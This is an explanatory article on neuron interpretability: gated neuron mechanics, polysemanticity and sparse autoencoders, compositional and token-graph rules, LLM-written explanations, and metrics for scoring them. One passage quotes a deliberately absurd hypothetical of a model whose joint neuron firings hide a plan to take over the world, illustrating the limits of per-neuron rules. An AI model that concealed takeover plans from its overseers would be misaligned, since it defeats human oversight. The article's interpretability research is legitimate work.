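# Can rule-like explanations of individual neurons predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs?

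## What is a rule-like explanation of a neuron, and what is it supposed to predict?

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns its input into a single number, its activation. In a language model, a neuron produces one activation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the tokens on which its activation is largest and look for what they share. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from October 2026, mentions a neuron whose strong activations occur on text about the Titanic. A rule-like explanation is a short statement of when a neuron is active, precise enough to check against new text, such as "active on text about the Titanic" for this neuron. It can also be written as a logical formula, a weighted sum, a text pattern or a small program.

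The Titanic rule fits imperfectly. The neuron also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Some activations that looked unrelated to the ship turned out to occur where the next word was "boat". Someone using only the rule to predict activations on text that wasn't used to write it will therefore get some right and others wrong. How often such predictions are right, for this neuron and for the hundreds of thousands of others in a large model, is an empirical question. So is the larger question of whether knowing when the neurons fire lets anyone predict what the model will write.

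### What a neuron computes

The older design is the easier one to follow. The neuron has a list of weights w, one for each entry of its input x. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products (written w·x), adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the nonlinearity:

activation = σ(w·x + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Since w·x is large when x points the same way as w, the neuron responds to one direction in its input. A rule is an attempt to describe that direction in words.

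Language models are nearly all transformers. In a transformer, x comes from a running vector at each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The neurons at issue here sit in the middle of each layer's MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), the part of the layer that works on one token at a time. In Llama, OLMo and many other current models they have a gate, which means two input vectors where the older neuron had one:

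activation = SiLU(gate·x) × (up·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smoothed ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The activation then multiplies one fixed output vector, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream:

new residual stream = old residual stream + activation × output vector (summed over all neurons in the layer)

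The output vector is the same on every input, and only the multiplier changes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is one that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction. A common way to read an output vector, set out in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), is to multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for each possible next token. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

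A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. If gate·x is 3 and up·x is 2, SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If up·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector as strongly as it added it before. A ReLU neuron cannot do this because its activation is never negative. A gated neuron can therefore have two different functions, one for each sign, and researchers increasingly describe them separately, as the neuron's positive and negative poles. The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary because, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

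The gate's own sum can be negative too. With gate·x at −1 and up·x at −2, the activation is about +0.54. Such activations are small, but in at least some neurons they matter and are not just a side effect of the smoothing. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (ICLR 2026) zeroed only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small, specially chosen set of neurons, which sharply damaged a model's grammar. Doing the same to many more neurons outside that set left grammar largely intact.

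One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, shows how the signs of the gate and up values can make it hard to write a rule for a neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined it in *GLUScope* on about 20 million tokens of general text. Its output vector corresponds closely to the word "again", and both its input vectors to something like "minus again". In 67.7% of the activations, the gate value was positive and the up value negative, so the neuron was pushing "again" down. This is unexpected, because with such similar input vectors gate·x and up·x should usually share a sign and make the activation positive. The strongest of these activations tended to come where the next word was an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The cases that fit the obvious rule, where "again" is a likely next word (on "once", for instance, as in "once again"), occurred when gate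 and up were both negative, a combination that made up 17.34% of the total. Where both were positive, Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern; the strongest example fell on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed the "again" cases.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons have seemed not to fit any single rule. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, though the label depends partly on what the person describing it counts as one thing. The best-known example, in an image model, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. Cammarata now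 interprets it as a detector of pointed objects, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. The broader claim that most neurons can be interpreted this way started a dispute in 2026 that continues.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. On this view, a network stores more concepts (the literature says "features") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations can overlap because few features are present at once. Each neuron then takes part in many features and appears to respond to a mix of unrelated things. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct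 next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the network gets that one right and guesses among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two inputs, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

If superposition is right, it makes sense to look for features instead of neurons, and researchers can do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a larger set of learned directions, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features to a layer of 512 neurons. Each SAE feature has its own activation, so researchers write and test rules for features much as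 they do for neurons, often using the same tests. The drawback is that SAE features, unlike neurons, belong to an approximation of the model rather than to the model itself.

### Activation, effect and behaviour

Taken literally, the Titanic rule predicts only the neuron's activation. The weak version predicts a yes or no for each passage, and the strong version predicts a number for each token. People often also want the rule to predict the neuron's effect on the model's output, and ultimately want a set of such rules to predict the whole model's behaviour. Each of these predictions depends on the one before it, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A neuron's effect is its activation times its output vector, as later layers pass it on, and the model's behaviour comes from the effects of all its neurons together with everything else in the network.

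*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Such a description could be accurate about when a neuron fires without telling the reader what effect the firing has.

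Two neurons with the same firing rule can have opposite effects. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of neurons that respond when "review" is the model's current guess for the next word. An "enrichment" neuron adds more of the "review" direction to the residual stream, while a "depletion" neuron removes some of it. The rule "active when the next word is probably *review*" is correct for both. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, go further and define a neuron's role by its circuits, the connected units that drive it or use its output. They treat similarity among the texts that activate it as secondary.

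Even accurate rules for individual neurons may not predict a model's behaviour, because small error rates add up across many neurons. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. If every one of them had a rule that was right on 99% of tokens, the rules would still be wrong about some 3,000 neurons at each token. Many of those errors may be harmless, but the 99% accuracy doesn't show that they are. A rule for one neuron also cannot capture a concept that several neurons represent jointly, a limit that Mu and Andreas acknowledge in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), where the rules are logical formulas. In a deliberately absurd example reported by the Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Rules describing each neuron separately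 would be true but would not reveal the plan.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already treated these as separate requirements for a good set of features. They wanted people to be able to interpret when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and they also wanted the features to account for a significant part of what the layer does.

### Held-out and out-of-distribution inputs

The inputs used to find a rule are a poor test of it, whatever the rule is meant to predict. Suppose a researcher has ten passages on which a neuron fires strongly and a program that tries ten thousand candidate rules, each true of half of all passages. About ten of those rules will be true of all ten passages by chance. On new passages, these rules will do no better than a coin flip. The researcher can catch them by setting some inputs aside before the search begins and scoring the rules on those. These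 held-out inputs come from the same source as the rest, but nobody uses them to write the rule.

The test inputs must also include ones on which the neuron doesn't fire. If a neuron fires only for dogs, the rule "animals" will fit all of its strongest examples, and the error will show only when the rule is tested on other animals, such as cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes some well-known false explanations to looking only at strong activations.

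Testing a rule on held-out inputs can miss its failures, because those inputs share every peculiarity of their source. Bolukbasi and colleagues encountered this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model. They collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer. In one dataset, these sentences had an evident common theme, but the themes were different in other datasets, including BookCorpus, a collection of books. A rule written from any one of these datasets might have passed a held-out test on the same dataset and failed on another. Inputs of a different kind or from a different source are called out-of-distribution inputs, and predicting activations on them is a harder test for a rule.

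How much harder depends on what changes between the two sources. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a medical model whose decision is attributed to a neuron for "lung opacity", when the neuron actually responds to markings that particular hospitals put on their scans. If the marked scans are mostly the ones with opaque lungs, the wrong rule will do well on held-out scans from the same hospitals, however many are tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to make interpretability more scientific, recommends shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. For the lung neuron, that would mean scans that show opacity without the markings, and scans of healthy lungs with the markings.

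## How are rules for single neurons found?

A person can find a rule for a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. This takes time for each neuron, and the rule depends on what the person happens to notice. Researchers have automated the work with several methods, which differ mainly in the kind of rule they can produce. The rule may be a combination of named concepts, a pattern of tokens or an ordinary sentence.

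### Matching a neuron to a labelled concept

Logical formulas for neurons grew out of work on image networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared single neurons with a collection of images called Broden, in which people had already marked what was where. Broden has labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from scenes and objects to textures and colours, and most of the labels apply to individual pixels. In the networks that Bau and colleagues studied, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations and not just one number. Their procedure has four steps:

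1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark every pixel above the threshold as "on" and every other pixel as "off". The result is a binary mask.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels that carry each concept's label, and give the neuron the concept that matches best.

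The measure of a match is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels where concept and neuron are both on) / (pixels where at least one of them is on)

The IoU is 1 if the two areas coincide exactly and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If the neuron and the concept cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.04 means that each shares about 8% of its area with the other. An unrelated concept would share only about 0.5% of its area with the neuron, because the neuron is on in just 0.5% of all pixels. A neuron that barely passes therefore overlaps with the concept far more than it would by chance, but most of the pixels where it is on don't show the concept.

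To check the labels, raters looked at the image patches that most activated a neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe what those neurons respond to.

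Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are worth studying. They replaced the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If every direction in the layer matched concepts equally well, the number should have stayed about the same.

### Joining concepts into formulas

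A single concept often describes a neuron too crudely. This procedure gives the label "bullring" to one neuron in ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, with an IoU of 0.05. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and found that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. Their ten-concept formula includes pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

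Another of their formulas is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Invented numbers show how a search could arrive at it. Suppose that the neuron is on in 100 image patches:

| Rule | Patches the rule covers | Of these, neuron on | Rule or neuron on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 100 | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| water OR river | 125 | 80 | 145 | 0.55 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 90 | 75 | 115 | 0.65 |

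Adding "river" brings in 25 more patches, and the neuron is on in 20 of them. Adding "AND NOT blue" removes 35 patches. The neuron is on in five of these but off in the other 30, so the IoU rises.

A realistic list of concepts produces too many formulas to try them all this way. With 1,198 concepts and three ways of attaching the next one (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are more than 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. Their program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept in each of the three ways, scores the results, and keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

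For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and then nearly levelled off. This is still low. If a rule and a neuron cover areas of equal size, an IoU of 0.099 means that about 18% of each area overlaps with the other. The formulas also became much more specific. With one concept, 15 neurons had the label "pool table", while at length ten no two neurons had the same formula.

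Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 neurons themselves. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that the other 31% included at least some unrelated concepts. The judgement often took some imagination. For example, they interpreted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't have. Someone who reads the formula as "vertical rails" will expect the neuron to be on for a picture of a garden fence, but the formula itself predicts that it will be off.

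La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, loosened this dependence on a fixed list. The user lists any concepts of interest, including "vertical rails", and a segmentation model marks the image regions where they occur. The formula search then proceeds as before. In one test on ResNet-18, for the highest of five activation ranges, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's labels and 0.070 with human labels, so replacing the human labels seems to lose little. However, "water" in such a formula now means whatever the segmentation model marks as water, including its mistakes.

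The same search works on text if the concepts are properties of sentences. Mu and Andreas applied it to a model for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Their concepts included whether a given one of 2,000 common words appeared in the premise or in the hypothesis, parts of speech, and how many words the two sentences shared. They added an operator that stands for the five words closest in meaning to a given word. The IoU again rose as the rules got longer, and here it was still rising beyond 30 concepts.

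Many of the neurons followed crude rules. One fired mainly when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and pushed the model towards "contradiction". Mu and Andreas could use some of the formulas to write sentences that fooled the model. But a high IoU did not always come with an understandable rule. A neuron they marked "unclear" had an IoU of 0.586, far above the 0.123 of the "man" neuron. Its formula required that the premise contain a noun and that the hypothesis not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is true of nearly every pair of sentences. The neuron must therefore fire for roughly half of the pairs or more, so any rule that is almost always true will overlap heavily with it.

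The binary mask drastically simplifies a neuron's activations, because it records all values above the threshold as the same and discards the rest. Later researchers have written separate formulas for weaker activations, or replaced the formula with a weighted sum that predicts the activation's value.

### Why the best formula still needs a fresh test

Raising the maximum formula length can never worsen the best fit on the data searched, because the shorter formulas are still available. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 therefore doesn't by itself show that the longer formulas describe the neurons more accurately. In the example above, "AND NOT blue" is based on 35 patches, and only new images can show whether the neuron really doesn't respond to blue water.

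Formulas can easily fit a neuron by chance on Broden, even though the dataset contains many pixels. Each scene label has only 38 images on average. A search limited to three concepts and a beam of five still scores about 54,000 formulas per neuron, so very small differences in score determine which formula is chosen.

Beam search can also miss the best formula even on the data it searches. It keeps only the best few partial formulas at each step, so it can drop one that would have scored well after the next concept was added. In an example from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026), the best three-concept formula for one ResNet-18 neuron is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.0508. Beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.0451. Presumably "table OR chair" fits badly on its own, because tables and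 chairs also appear in many rooms where the neuron is off, so beam search dropped it before adding "dining room".

Their algorithm, first released in November 2025, is guaranteed to find the best formula without scoring all 15 billion. It does this by calculating limits on the IoU. Suppose that in the earlier example "river" on its own covers 35 patches, and that the neuron is on in 25 of them. "Water OR river" can then cover at most 60 + 25 = 85 patches where the neuron is on. It must also cover at least the 40 patches where "water" applies and the neuron is off. Its IoU therefore cannot exceed 85/140, or 0.61, however much the two concepts overlap. (The true value in the table is 0.55.)

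The algorithm computes an upper bound of this kind, and a lower bound, for each partial formula and all its possible extensions. It extends the formulas with the highest upper bounds first. When one formula's upper bound falls below another's lower bound, the algorithm discards the first formula and all its possible extensions. For an average ResNet-18 neuron, it had to compute the exact IoU of only 47 formulas. It took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search on the same machine, but faster versions of beam search took only about two minutes.

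With Broden's overlapping labels, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Among the neurons where the two methods disagreed, using the best formula raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Even 0.041 is barely above the cut-off that Bau and colleagues used for calling a neuron a detector. So even the best available formula of three concepts describes these neurons badly, and beam search's misses explain little of the poor fit.

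The "best" formula is also only the one that scores highest on this collection of images, however small its lead. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the optimal formula is "(house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1633. Beam search found "(house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1632. There is no reason to expect a difference of 0.0001 to hold on new images.

Sometimes two formulas fit the data equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while their algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two have the same IoU because no image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room. On such an image, the beam search formula predicts that the neuron is off and the other predicts that it is on. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer their version because it doesn't suggest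 that anyone has checked ball pits in dining rooms. That is a fair reason to prefer it as a description, but it isn't evidence of how the neuron would respond to such an image.

The guarantee covers only formulas that add one concept at a time from a given list, up to a given length, which was three in these experiments. The algorithm also slows down when nearly every input has several labels, as happens with sentences because each contains many words. La Rosa and Gilpin name the language inference data as a difficult case.

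### Patterns of tokens

When the input is text, a rule can refer to the tokens themselves, so nobody has to label anything. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built such rules for all 18,432 MLP neurons of a small six-layer language model. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most and built the rule from ten of them.

To find the shortest stretch of text that still makes the neuron fire strongly, the program starts with the token in each passage where the activation peaks. It adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. It then replaces each token in that stretch with a blank and measures how far the activation drops, to see which tokens matter. A second language model, DistilBERT, suggests plausible substitutes for the important tokens, and the program keeps every substitute that preserves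 at least half of the activation.

The program combines the surviving stretches of text into a graph that ends in the tokens on which the neuron fires. The graph keeps the important context tokens and replaces the others with wildcards that match any token. In one neuron's graph, for example, the neuron fires on "except" after any of several words, such as "everyone". To predict the activation on a new token, the program looks for that token among the graph's endings, then checks backwards through the text for a matching path. If it finds one, it predicts the activation stored with that path. Otherwise, it predicts zero.

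Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on the ten passages set aside for each neuron, counting the neuron as firing when it reached half of its maximum. In the first layer, 67% of the predicted firings were real (the precision) and the graphs predicted 84% of the real firings (the recall). In the sixth layer, precision was 38% and recall 68%. The graphs did better overall than a simple table of the tokens on which the neuron had fired before, but their performance declines steeply with depth. Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express, and ten passages contain only a few of those words.

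The test was also lenient. All the test passages came from the neuron's own top 20, so the test could not measure how often a graph would predict firings in ordinary text where the neuron stays silent. The model's activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons from firing at once, which tends to make each one easier to interpret.

One clear advantage of a graph over a sentence is that a program can search it and compare it with others. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs this way. They also found a neuron whose graph contained a wide variety of apparently unrelated tokens. Each token belonged to a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text, as in "ab … ab". A person can see this in the graph and predict that the neuron will fire on other repeated sequences, but the graph itself can only predict firings on the tokens it lists.

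### Absence and counting rules in attention features

All of these methods start from a neuron's behaviour on a set of inputs. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derived rules from the weights of the language model GPT-2 small. Their rules describe features rather than neurons. Sparse autoencoders had learned these features from the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. The work is still relevant to neurons because it uncovered kinds of rule that are easy to miss when looking only at inputs that strongly activate a feature.

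At each token, an attention head gives every token up to that point a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then sums what those tokens contribute, in proportion to their weights. For a feature of the head's output, this comes to

feature activation = ReLU(sum over tokens of: attention weight × contribution)

if one leaves out a constant. An earlier token thus raises the activation if it attracts attention from the current token and also makes a positive contribution. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule, because other words may stand between the two tokens. One feature in the first layer is active on "then" when "If" came earlier.

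Because the attention weights always add up to 1, a token can also suppress a feature by drawing attention away from the token that would have activated it. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. One feature they found is active on "com" after "://" at the end of web addresses, but not if "twitter" appears in the sequence, because "com" attends more to "twitter" than to "://" and "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the feature. Counting rules arise when many tokens share the attention and the feature's activation depends on how many there are. Another feature in the first layer tended to be more active when "games" had appeared several times.

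Someone who reads the strongest examples of the web address feature will describe it as "end of a web address". None of those examples contains "twitter", so the reader will miss the exception. Friedman and colleagues looked for such distractors in the weights and found that even in the first layer, more than a quarter of features had one. To confirm the effect, they put one to four copies of the distracting word in front of texts that activated the feature. The activation fell further with each copy.

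For the skip-gram rules, their program selected 10,000 promising pairs of tokens or lower-level features for each feature and ranked them by importance. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, though the descriptions were less accurate in later layers. A list of 100 pairs is precise but long. The test was also lenient, because it used the feature's strongest examples and random texts on which it was inactive, with few near misses such as the "twitter" addresses. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours rules that predict too many activations.

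Neurons may well have exceptions of the same kind, since the MLP blocks read what the attention heads have written to the residual stream. The formula search is better suited to finding these exceptions than methods that start from examples that strongly activate the neuron, because it also examines the places where the neuron is off. This lets it find conditions such as "AND NOT blue".

### Rules in words

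For language models, the usual approach today is to have another language model write the rule. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, describe two common versions. In one, the explainer model receives the five passages that activate the neuron most strongly, as a list of tokens with each activation scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and completes a sentence about the main thing the neuron detects. In the other, it receives the top 20 passages as normal text with the activating tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. Both prompts begin with three solved examples. The procedure is the same for neurons and SAE features.

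This removes the need for a list of concepts and lets the rule go beyond the words in the examples. An explainer given examples of a neuron firing on "Monday", "Thursday" and "Sunday" will write "days of the week", which also covers the other four. A token graph built from the same passages would cover them only if DistilBERT generated them. A model can also describe things that no dataset has labels for, such as vertical rails or repeated sequences.

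The formula search compares thousands of candidates and keeps the one that best fits data that include cases where the neuron is off. The explainer receives only cases where the neuron is on, so no example can count against a rule that is too broad. In the basic procedure, it also writes just one description and doesn't check it.

The wording of the descriptions also varies between runs. Boggust and colleagues repeatedly described the same SAE features, using different samples of each feature's examples. The version with activation numbers produced identical wording 12.2% of the time, and the version with marked text never did. Some of this variation is harmless rephrasing, but it makes it hard for a program to tell whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

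Semantic regexes are a proposed form of description between formulas and free text. They are written in a small formal language with separate symbols for an exact string, all forms of a word and a category of meaning. These symbols can follow one another, serve as alternatives or apply only in a given context. For example, the description of a feature that is active on times such as "5 p.m." is the category "time" followed by the exact string "p.m.".

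On automated tests with SAE features, these descriptions were about as accurate as free text. Their median length was 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for the two free-text versions, and repeated generation gave an identical description 33.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged all the descriptions, so the comparison partly reflects how well that model handles each format.

Boggust and colleagues also had 24 AI experts use the descriptions to write phrases that they expected to activate a feature, plus one near miss that they expected not to. The experts did as well or better with the semantic regex than with the free-text description on nine of the 12 features. For the "p.m." feature, one person given the free-text description thought that any evening time would activate it and left out "p.m.".

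On two of the features, however, free text did clearly better. One was active on days of the week inside full sentences. Its semantic regex gave only the category "days of the week", and many participants answered with a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly, even though the added words didn't accurately describe when the feature is active.

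Rules in formal notation still require some judgement. The category "time" in a semantic regex has to be interpreted, and even "water" in a logical formula depends on whoever labelled the pixels. But once the labels exist, a program can check "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" against every image and get the same answer each time. With an ordinary-language explanation such as "days of the week indicating specific events", another language model usually has to decide whether the Monday in a given sentence indicates a specific event.

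## How is the accuracy of a neuron's rule measured?

To score a rule, a judge (a program, a person or a language model) applies it to each test input, and the researcher compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, puts nearly all published tests into one form:

score = M(a, c)

The list a holds the neuron's activations, the list c records whether (or how probably) the rule applies to each input, and the measure M turns the two lists into one number. The 19 studies that the three researchers fitted into this form differ in M, the source of c, the choice of inputs, and whether an entry stands for a pixel, a token or a whole input. Two studies can therefore agree about every input they share and still give the same rule very different scores.

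### Yes-or-no predictions

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. A rule correctly predicts 900 of these firings (true positives, TP) and misses 100 (false negatives, FN). It also wrongly predicts a firing on 5% of the other 99,000 tokens, giving 4,950 false positives (FP) and 94,050 true negatives (TN). The last column of the table gives the scores of a rule that never predicts a firing.

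| Measure | Formula | The rule | "Never fires" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all tokens | 95% | 99% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 92.5% | 50% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.26 | 0 |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.15 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. It is high here because the neuron is silent on almost every token. The rule "never fires" beats the real rule by four points, even though it contains no information about when the neuron is active. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on tokens where the neuron fires with the success rate on tokens where it is silent. By this measure, "never fires" scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. The real rule scores 92.5%, which still obscures its main fault, that 85% of the 5,850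 firings it predicts don't happen. There are so many false predictions because the rule's 5% error rate on silent tokens applies to 99 times as many tokens as the neuron fires on.

A rule that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The rule "active on *stop*" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers every other "stop". Narrowing the rule to "active on *stop* after *don't*" gives high precision but low recall, because it leaves out "won't". F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high. For the neuron in the table, the rule "always fires" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, so its F1 is only 0.02. F1 and IoU always rank rules in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

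Some researchers swap the names of precision and recall because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, with the neuron's firing as the prediction and the concept's presence as the truth. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

### Graded predictions

Like the binary masks of the formula search, all of these measures ignore how strongly the neuron fires. Simulation takes it into account. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave GPT-4 an explanation of a neuron in GPT-2 XL and had it predict the neuron's activation at every token of a passage. Their usual score was the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s:

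correlation = average of [(a − mean of a) × (s − mean of s)] / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions makes no difference, so a judge that predicts half the real value of every activation still scores 1. Strong activations count for more than weak ones because they are further from the mean. The same formula gives 0.36 for the yes-or-no rule in the table.

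Another measure suits judges that give each input a probability. The researcher sorts the inputs by that probability and lowers the threshold step by step, which traces out a curve of precision against recall. The area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is

AUPRC = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall × precision at that threshold)

Suppose a judge ranks five passages, and the neuron fires on the first and the third. The first passage raises recall from 0 to 50% at a precision of 100%. The third raises it to 100% at a precision of 67%. The AUPRC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of roughly the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so even an AUPRC of 0.2 is far better than chance for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs.

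Simulation is expensive because the judge must predict a number for each token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In one, called detection, the judge uses the explanation to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. Detection accuracy is the share of these predictions that are right. Scoring 100,000 features this way cost about $590 with Llama 70B as the judge, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

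Detection doesn't require the judge to find the right token. In a companion test called fuzzing, the judge sees each passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. An explanation that names the right tokens but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so a gap between the two scores helps show what the explanation is missing.

### Two sanity checks

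A useful measure should give a clearly worse rule a lower score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng check whether the score falls in two tests, which both start with the concept that best describes a neuron and the inputs labelled as containing it. The missing labels test deletes half of these labels at random, which imitates a rule that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The extra labels test adds labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a rule that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs.

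For the neuron that fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, a perfect rule and its two damaged versions would score as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Half the labels missing | 99.5% | 75% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Twice as many labels | 99% | 99.5% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.5 |

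Half of the firings that the doubled rule predicts are false, but its balanced accuracy drops by only half a point. This drop is smaller for neurons that fire more rarely. If a neuron fires on a fraction γ of inputs, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)). F1 always falls by a third and precision by half. Many neurons fire rarely, as SAE features do by design, so this problem is common in practice.

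The researchers ran both checks on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ideal neurons. A measure passed only if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in every test. Five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, AUPRC and cosine similarity (Pearson correlation without subtracting the means). Recall and balanced accuracy failed the extra labels test, and precision failed the missing labels test. Plain accuracy and Spearman correlation failed both. Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the activations, so it depends mostly on the order of the many inputs that barely activate the neuron.

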